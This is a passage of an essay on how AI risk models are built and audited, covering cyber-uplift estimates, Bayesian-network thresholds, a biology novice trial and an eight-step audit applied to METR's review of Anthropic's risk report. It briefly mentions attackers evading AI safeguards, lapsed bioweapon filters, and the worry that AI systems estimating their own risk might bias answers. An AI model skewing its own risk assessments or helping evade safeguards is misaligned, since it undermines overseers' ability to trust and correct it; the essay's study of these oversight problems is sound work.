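| With AI, every guess low | 10 | 3 | 6% | $50 million | $90 million |
| With AI, every guess high | 15 | 6 | 12% | $70 million | $756 million |

If the attack has four steps and AI makes each one an eighth more likely to work, the chance of success rises from 5% to 8% (1.125⁴ ≈ 1.6). An expert who overestimates the chance of success with AI by an eighth at every step could therefore produce the whole increase by mistake.

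### Measurements and guesses

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups and attempts | Estimated from police, media and security-company reports | Judged |
| Chance of completing each step | Judged, with some survey data | Judged |
| Damage per success | Reported losses, which differ widely between sources | Judged |
| Benchmark score | Assumed too low to matter | Measured |

The benchmark score is the only direct measurement in the right-hand column, and nobody has data linking such a score to the success of real attacks. Even the left-hand column is uncertain, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. Every entry in a sample of the step estimates carries a note that the source material or data is weak.

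Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would catch altered probabilities. They changed three of the twelve in one scenario, rewrote the reasoning to match, and warned him only that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For one step, the team had replaced its original estimate of 50% with 85%, and he suggested 60%. So he could spot a large error, but the test can't show whether 50% or 60% was right, and it had only one reviewer.

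The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Among the nine scenarios, the estimated uplift from existing AI was largest for amateur phishing. Phishing depends on fooling people, which neither benchmark tests, so the experts had to infer an AI's ability to deceive from its ability to solve hacking puzzles. That inference may be sound, since AI abilities tend to improve together, but the hacking benchmark adds little evidence for it.

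Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out any response by defenders and assumed that attackers could get around all of an AI's safeguards.

### Language models in place of experts

The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, twice, for a single scenario, a ransomware attack in which criminals lock up a small company's files and demand payment. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have cost too much, so the team instead told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts.

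The ransomware scenario had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies the estimates together, the humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because such an AI could do the easier ones too. Humans also made odd mistakes. One gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI.

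In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the calculation implied that existing AI reduces the damage. The simulated experts attributed this to unreliable tools getting in skilled attackers' way, which is plausible. But part of the reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the team calculates an average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*, as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, so the average is $5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls by 60%, to $2 million.

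The 22-expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discussed whether language models could do this job. People who built SaferAI's method and the Berkeley method described below helped write the paper, so it is partly a review of their own work, though a frank one. Jackson and colleagues think simulated experts are promising because few people know both AI and the relevant field. They also see a circularity, since AI systems would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves, and more capable ones might have reasons to bias their answers. Earlier tests had shown that simulated estimates are coherent and move in the right direction, but not that they are accurate. Agreement with human experts can't establish accuracy either, because groups of human experts disagree with one another.

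Simulated experts are therefore good enough for finding which inputs matter most, which a team can check by varying the inputs, but not yet for estimating how much damage to expect. Eight of the nine cyber scenarios depend on them for those estimates.

### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

Regulators who want a threshold need to know whether a system has crossed it. The January paper from Berkeley proposes checking this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact changes the odds of another. SaferAI also uses such networks, mainly to combine the steps of one attack. The Berkeley version puts attackers, AI abilities and defences into one diagram whose final node is the threshold.

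In a small invented network, experts think there is a 40% chance that a new model writes phishing emails as well as a professional. If it does, they see a 30% chance that phishing losses will pass a level the regulator considers intolerable, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 15%. Testers then find that the emails look professional. Their test gives this result 90% of the time when the model does write as well as a professional and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so the 40% rises to 75% (0.36 / 0.48). The chance of intolerable losses rises to about 24%. If the regulator's threshold for action is 20%, the test result triggers action. Better email filters might halve the 30% to 15%, which would bring the overall chance down to 12.5%, below the threshold.

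An estimate of harm that shows which findings would change it, and has a fixed rule for updating on new evidence, is more useful to a regulator than a benchmark score. Some of the evidence for such an estimate already exists. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had researched and written, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Phishing figures published by security companies are less reliable because those companies also sell protection against it.

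But somebody still has to choose the 30% and the 5%. Jackson and colleagues published only illustrative networks, and concluded that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. The number of judgements also grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. The 20% line is a choice about how much risk people should have to accept, which can't be settled with data alone.

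### Forecasts and a laboratory trial

Biology offers a rare chance to compare expert judgement with an experiment. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Most specialists did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the risk had just risen fivefold.

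In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, which is one way it might raise the risk. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models while doing tasks in a real laboratory that resemble parts of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

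So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, it would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the completion rate, but would very probably have detected a fivefold rise. The result therefore counts against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but is consistent with a modest benefit.

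The trial weakens the inference from a high test score to danger, because an AI can match virologists on written problems while the person it advises still ruins the cells. The trial does not refute the forecast, which also covered trained people and concerned an event too rare for any trial to observe.

Whether the result holds for later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, better advice may not help them much. If they asked poor questions or followed wrong answers, a later model could remove the obstacle quickly. The completion rates alone do not distinguish between these explanations. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down went out of date within about a year, and this one could too. Regulators would learn more from a repeat of the trial with current models than from more forecasts, because they could compare the new result with the one from 2025.

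Trials can't fully replace judgement, because they are slow, they only measure systems that already exist, and nobody can run one on state spies attacking a government. But they can check individual links in a larger model, as the workshop also recommended. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for cyber uplift trials before the results come in, which would test their experts.

### What the numbers can decide

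The best argument for numerical estimates is that people can notice when they are wrong. A company that predicts a "significant" increase in cybercrime can defend that word whatever happens, but if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its builders have to find the mistake. Two experts who disagree about a total can also trace the disagreement to a particular step. Checking predictions against actual losses is difficult in practice, because attackers' AI and defenders' AI are improving together, and because researchers are losing the baseline of attacks carried out without AI as criminals adopt it.

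A single figure looks more certain than the guesses behind it, which was the Lewis review's criticism of Rasmussen's risk estimates. SaferAI reports wide ranges, but they miss some errors because the team assumed that every successful attack uses a route on its list. If two listed routes each work 5% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one works is 9.75%. A third, equally effective route that was not listed would raise this to 14.3%, and the experts' ranges would not account for that route.

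Success at different steps of an attack can also have a common cause, as the failures in the reactors Rasmussen studied did. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI that is good at one step is probably good at others. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be bad or good at each of two steps, succeeding 20% of the time if bad and 80% if good. Its average chance of completing both is 25% if its abilities at the two steps are unrelated, and 34% if it is always either good at both or bad at both. SaferAI's procedure accounts for some of this link by drawing all the values in one run from the same expert, but not all of it.

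Expected damage is also the wrong measure for the catastrophic events that California's SB 53 describes. An average of $50 million a year could come from a $50 million attack every year or a $5 billion attack once a century, and only the second would be catastrophic under the law. Murray and colleagues say that models should treat extreme cases separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

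Because every model leaves out some scenarios, the workshop's participants thought many current estimates were lower bounds. If a regulator limited expected damage to $1 billion a year, a lower bound of $1.1 billion would show that a system exceeds the limit. A lower bound of $160 million would not show that it complies, since six more scenarios of the same size would bring the total to $1.12 billion. Companies deciding whether to release a model usually need to show that they comply, and a lower bound alone can't establish that.

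Numerical estimates of harm are better suited to choosing between defences than to predicting total damage. Two models may give totals that differ tenfold and still both show that better email filters would prevent more damage than staff training. The workshop recommended building several models on different assumptions and looking for this kind of agreement, as climate scientists do. SaferAI's nine scenarios can't provide this check because they largely share the same benchmarks and experts.

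## How a model of AI risk should be audited

American bank regulators have already worked out how to check models that, like SaferAI's, depend on expert judgement. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and known as SR 11-7, counts any method that produces quantitative estimates as a model, even if all its inputs are qualitative. It calls for banks to subject each model to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. At IIASA, Keepin had the reason and the skill, and reproduced the energy model's results by hand, but he lacked the influence.

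An audit of an AI-risk model can borrow from banking, epidemiology and energy research. It has eight steps, and those that take the least work come first because there is little point in grading the inputs of a calculation that nobody can repeat. The auditor should set the pass criterion for each step before starting, because people otherwise tend to adjust it to fit the result. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote two of its risk thresholds, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argued that such thresholds should be much harder to change, especially when a model is about to cross one.

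### Repeat the calculation, then vary it

The first step in an audit is to rerun the model's code and check whether it reproduces the published results. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London used its simulation CovidSim to estimate that 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything about the coronavirus. A week later the government ordered a lockdown, relying partly on the model. When the team released its code that spring, programmers attacked it as unreliable. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who had helped set up a scheme for checking research code, reran the study and got numbers mostly within 5% of the published ones.

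A model passes if an outsider can use the published code and inputs to reproduce every figure that officials will see, within a tolerance the modellers stated beforehand. The widely shared AI 2027 graph would have failed, because the model did not produce it. Passing proves very little about whether the figures are accurate. Eglen's check, for example, showed only that CovidSim had produced the Imperial team's numbers.

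The second step is to vary all the uncertain inputs together. Suppose a lab's pace of research equals the smaller of two numbers, the speed of its coding and the speed of its experiments, and both are 1 today. Raising either speed alone to 5 leaves the pace at 1, so an analyst who changes one input at a time will conclude that neither matters. But raising both to 5 raises the pace to 5.

As a model gains inputs, tests that change one input at a time are confined to a smaller share of the possible combinations. If ten inputs are each scaled to run from −1 to 1, the combinations form a ten-dimensional cube with a volume of 2^10, or 1,024. Tests that move one input at a time from the centre stay within a ball of radius 1, whose volume is π^5/120, or about 2.55. That is about 0.25% of the cube.

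CovidSim passed the first step easily but did badly on the second, which Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues carried out in 2021. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters mattered most, and that uncertainty about those 19 grew by up to 300% in the results. They also found that the model fitted the observed data poorly, and that varying its parameters could not fix this.

To pass an audit, modellers should publish the spread of results when every uncertain input varies at once and name the inputs that cause most of it. A conclusion that officials want to rely on should hold in, for example, nine runs out of ten. No single date from the AI Futures Model would pass, since a change in the shape of one curve moved its milestone by five years. Few modellers do this kind of analysis voluntarily. Lo Piano and colleagues cite a review which found that only about 5% of studies using energy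 models of IIASA's general type assessed any quantifiable uncertainty.

### Grade the inputs and question the question

**Step 3: Grading the source of each input.** A range of 10% to 30% looks the same whether it comes from a thousand measurements or an informal conversation. The NUSAP method, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed, records the difference. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The numeral, unit and spread give the ordinary figure with its error bar. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how it was produced, usually from 0 to 4 on each criterion.

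A grader might score three inputs from models described earlier as follows. The scores are illustrative, and another grader would differ by a point or two on some of them.

| Input | Measures the right thing | Data behind it | Rigour of method | Independent cross-check | Theory behind it | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a reactor's pump fails | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Acemoglu's 23% of suitable tasks worth automating within ten years | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
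| AI 2027's assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Acemoglu's figure scores well on data and method because it came from a proper study, but badly on the first criterion because that study was about computer vision.

The auditor then compares each input's pedigree score with the result of the second step. A weak input can stay if it hardly affects the answer, and a strong one can stay even if it dominates the answer. The dangerous inputs are both weak and influential, like the 10%. A model passes if none of its main drivers scores below 10, or if the summary lists the weak ones next to the headline figure. The second option is important because a model of an unprecedented event will nearly always have weak main drivers.

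**The fourth step is to ask who framed the question.** Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 because varying a model's inputs can't show that it answers the wrong question. Lo Piano and colleagues describe its seven-point checklist, which partly repeats the steps above. The remaining points cover whether a large model was used to impress when a small one would do, which assumptions nobody wrote down, whether outsiders can inspect the model, and whether anyone has narrowed or inflated the uncertainty for a purpose. Inflated uncertainty can help a company whose product is harmful, because a regulator who sees a huge range may decide to do nothing.

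The most useful point on the list is to do "the right sums, not just the sums right". GATE's planner calculates how much AI investment would maximise consumption, but a finance minister usually wants to know what actual investors will do. To pass on this point, modellers should state who commissioned the model and which framings they rejected, and they should have given at least one informed opponent the chance to propose a rival framing and see it run.

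The European Commission's 2015 guidelines on impact assessment recommended sensitivity auditing. This is weaker evidence for the checklist than CovidSim provides, because a recommendation doesn't show that anyone has used the checklist to catch a bad model.

### Check the record and the money

**Step 5. Scoring past forecasts.** In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best included satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) uses these results to assess how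 good long-range forecasting had been.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. The accuracy of such a forecast can be measured with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), where lower is better. Giving all 100 items a 92.5% chance when 45 came true scores 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or 0.47. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

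In Kahn and Wiener's defence, the book's subtitle calls it a framework for speculation, they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and many items are too vague to judge. Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so there is no other score to compare theirs with. But Muehlhauser points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that implied chances of up to 83%, so they must have thought the first list more probable than that. Like IIASA's scenarios, the book combined a disclaimer with confident numbers.

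A model passes if its builders have published dated forecasts with probabilities and those forecasts beat a simple rule, such as "the recent trend continues". The same test applies to sceptical models. Modellers with no forecasting record shouldn't fail outright, but officials should know that none of their forecasts have been scored. Kokotajlo's team published grades of its own forecasts, which most forecasters don't do, but an auditor should choose the questions.

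Forecasts can change what they predict, which complicates an audit. In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Chip companies built their plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Warnings can instead prevent what they predict. If a model predicts a disaster and the government prevents it, the forecast looks wrong. So modellers should give one forecast for the case where governments act and another for the case where they don't. The AI Futures Project did half of this in November, when it predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed down.

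**The sixth step is to check funding and access.** According to RAND's report, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had to take the score on trust.

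A model or audit passes if it lists every payment, every kind of special access and everyone who could have blocked publication, and if people with a stake in the answer did not choose the auditor. Few current AI audits meet the last condition.

### State what the model is for, and until when

**Step 7 is to state the model's permitted uses.** The 2011 bank guidance warned that even a sound model can do damage when people use it for the wrong purpose, and it told banks to consider formal limits on use. The NRC set a similar limit in 1979 when it let its staff use Rasmussen's probabilities to compare reactor designs but not as the main basis for a decision.

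In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport cancelled the award of the West Coast main line rail franchise after finding mistakes in its own calculations, some of which confused amounts before and after inflation. The cancellation cost taxpayers about £50 million. The Treasury then reviewed the models that departments relied on and in 2015 published the Aqua Book, a guide to quality in government analysis. It separates three roles: the commissioner who asks for the analysis, the analyst who does it, and an assurer who tells the commissioner whether it is good enough for the purpose. A model of AI risk passes this step if somebody in the assurer's position has signed a short list of the decisions it may and may not inform.

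**Step 8: Date for review or withdrawal.** The 2011 guidance called for banks to review every model at least once a year. Models of AI risk need more frequent reviews, and certain events should also trigger one, such as a new system that exceeds what the model assumed. To pass the audit, a model should have a named person with the power to withdraw it, and its approval should lapse if nobody renews it. The 10^26 compute threshold shows why approval should lapse by default. Biden's order introduced it, and California's first formal review of whether to change it is due more than three years later.

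Bank regulators have since relaxed their own rules. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. Its attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and comparison with real outcomes, but supervisors will no longer criticize banks for ignoring it. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. The regulators cited supervisory experience and industry feedback but gave no figures. Exempting simple arithmetic would be a mistake for models of AI risk, because Acemoglu's estimate, which is four numbers multiplied together, shaped official projections more than GATE did.

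### Sixteen employees and a survey

The best-documented audit of an AI risk argument so far is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". The review agreed with that conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it.

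Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have looked the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand.

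The survey also began with a note to employees that it would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these follow-ups and had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone, but Anthropic did not follow up with people who had given a reassuring answer.

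METR's more important objection was to the question Anthropic had asked, whether AI could fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments and people only chose the direction. This is a failure at step 4, and it looks more serious now that METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed with people still in charge.

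METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. In its own tests, METR had found Opus 4.6 less capable than the worrying scenario required, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Evidence from public use only becomes available after release, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

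METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the missing answer and to restore the word "modest", which the company had left out of its description of the survey. On 29 April, two days after METR delivered its finished review, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in August that the Trust had not yet requested one. The August report also gives scores on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an unreleased model, which is more informative than a box marked "<50%". But according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic set out its argument about automated research less formally than its argument about misalignment, so the part METR had criticised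 was still the less developed one.

An audit of a written argument is much better at checking the risks it covers than at finding the ones it omits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the biggest correction, which had nothing to do with METR. Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. METR had reviewed only the section on automated research. Even a reviewer of the weapons section might have missed the gap, because Anthropic had not thought of the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, just as Rasmussen's team had given little thought to cable fires.

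### Who should do the auditing

Most AI forecasting models have had no audit. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. This is true of the field in general, but titotal, a volunteer, did all three for the AI 2027 model in 2025.

RAND's report would do fairly well on step 6. It acknowledges feedback from Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts it discusses, and discloses that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The use of language models is a reason for some caution, because they learn from published writing about AI and are likely to reproduce the field's common opinions, including its opinion of its own weaknesses. The finding about missing audits is still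 easy to believe, because anyone who knew of a systematic audit programme could have pointed to it.

Sarma and colleagues want universities, governments and civil society to share the job of testing forecasts, independently of the companies the forecasts are about. One way to secure independence is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. Auditors passed far fewer polluting factories, and the factories then cut their pollution.

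The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence than most proposals for AI governance have, but it changed several things at once, so its results can't be credited to random assignment alone. It would also be difficult to copy for AI. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, whereas a lottery to audit a takeoff model would have perhaps half a dozen entrants, many of whom know one another and the companies. A fund that pays auditors, combined with surprise re-checks by a second auditor, could start sooner than a lottery. The Trust's new power is only a small step in this direction, since Anthropic still selects the reviewers that the Trust approves.

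Others have proposed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists from many countries assess the published research for governments. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which partly fits this description. But the IPCC relies on a separate programme in which dozens of research groups run the same experiments on their own climate models and publish the differences. AI has no such programme and only a handful of takeoff models. If a panel summarised those models now, it might give them more authority than is justified. Getting the existing teams to run their models on the same inputs would cost less and would give the panel results to assess.

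In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop, Jackson and colleagues similarly want institutions that maintain and update models for estimating harm over time. Auditors need such institutions too, because a model that nobody maintains will fail step 8, however good it was at first.

### The checklist applied to one forecast

Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is a good test case because it is old enough to have a track record. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI able to transform the economy. She based her estimate of the computation required on the computation done by living things. At the low end, a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, does 10^24 operations. At the high end, all the animal brains in evolutionary history did about 10^41. She weighted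 several such anchors, allowed for falling costs and better algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050.

| Step | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce | Cotra published the calculations, but RAND found no systematic attempt by others to reproduce models of this kind | Ready, mostly untested |
| 2. Vary inputs | Wide probability distributions, and an answer that depends heavily on them | Partial pass |
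| 3. Grade inputs | Good data on chip prices, very little on how brains compare with AI | Fail, though she said so openly |
| 4. Framing | Assumes that computing power is the main obstacle, which critics disputed | Partial pass |
| 5. Past forecasts | Progress in algorithms was much faster than assumed | Fail |
| 6. Funding and access | Her employer made grants on AI risk and she disclosed her role | Pass |
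| 7. Permitted uses | Supports planning for transformative AI within decades, but no particular year | Needs a written limit |
| 8. Review date | None, though Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022 | Fail |

The fifth row matters most. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given ability every two to three years. Epoch AI's later estimate for language models was about eight months. Over the six years to 2026, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement about fivefold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 500-fold. The two figures don't describe exactly the same abilities, but that can't explain a hundredfold gap. The error made the forecast too late, although critics had often called the model alarmist.

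The model also had a weakness that better data on algorithms would not have fixed. RAND cites a critic who observed that uncertainty about the brain may outweigh everything else, so people who start with different beliefs about the brain may barely change their minds after seeing the calculation. A model like this is useful for showing people where they disagree, but an official who needed a date should not have taken one from it in 2020. An audit could have shown this at the time using only the second and third steps.

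### Speed, borrowed authority and secrets

People who expect AI to automate research within a year or two may think there is no time for audits. The CovidSim case gives them some support. Eglen finished his check about eleven weeks after the Imperial team's forecast, and Edeling and colleagues published almost a year after it, when the decision was long past. METR delivered its review 52 days after receiving Anthropic's supplementary evidence. By then Anthropic had a far more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

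But much of the delay comes from starting late. Imperial's team released its code only after the lockdown had begun, and Häfele and Rogner needed just five minutes to rerun their energy model with Keepin's changes. If modellers had to hand over working code and a list of ranges when they briefed an official, an auditor could do the first two steps in days and the slower ones while the model was in provisional use. The new bank guidance lets a bank use a model before anyone has validated it if the need is urgent, provided that users know its limitations and the bank restricts its use or watches it more closely.

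In a still faster review, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it whether the draft of the August report was faithful to them. The Next Web reports that this took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fully address them first. An AI reviewer that can read everything may be very good at finding omissions, but it can't satisfy step 6. Claude acknowledged this by beginning its review with its conflict of interest.

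A well-organised audit can still only go so fast, because scoring forecasts requires waiting for outcomes. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. Even then, officials should not treat the lack of time as evidence for whichever forecast is available.

Audits may also do harm by making weak models look respectable. Under Gujarat's old system, a certificate from a paid auditor made a dirty factory look clean. METR's review could mislead in a milder way. A hurried reader could learn that METR agrees the risk is very low, which is true, without learning that Anthropic's own evidence hadn't persuaded METR.

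METR's format reduces the danger by rating each claim separately for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement, so a claim could receive "Agree" beside "Significant issue(s)". Auditors should also refuse to give an overall pass, because officials will remember it and forget the separate ratings. They should publish their failures too. The Lewis review did both well by endorsing Rasmussen's method and refusing to endorse his total. These practices do not prevent selective quotation, but they make it easy for an opponent to look up the rest of the audit, which is impossible with an unaudited model.

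The hardest objection is that much of the evidence is secret. METR saw material about the survey that the public did not, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR wants to end that power. Anthropic later removed most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its speed. An auditor who has seen the evidence can at least tell readers whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Jackson and colleagues favour tiers of disclosure. A workable version might give the public the method and results, regulators the data, and a second auditor everything.

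Where only one auditor has seen the evidence, officials should give it more weight as a reason for caution than as a reason for permission. Wrongly trusting an auditor's word that a system is dangerous causes some delay, but wrongly trusting its word that a system is safe could do far more harm. The company also has a motive to make the evidence of safety look good, though it may sometimes gain from seeming further ahead than it is. METR's November estimate would still be a good enough reason for a regulator to demand the unredacted figures, but not for a legislature to write a date for automated research into law.
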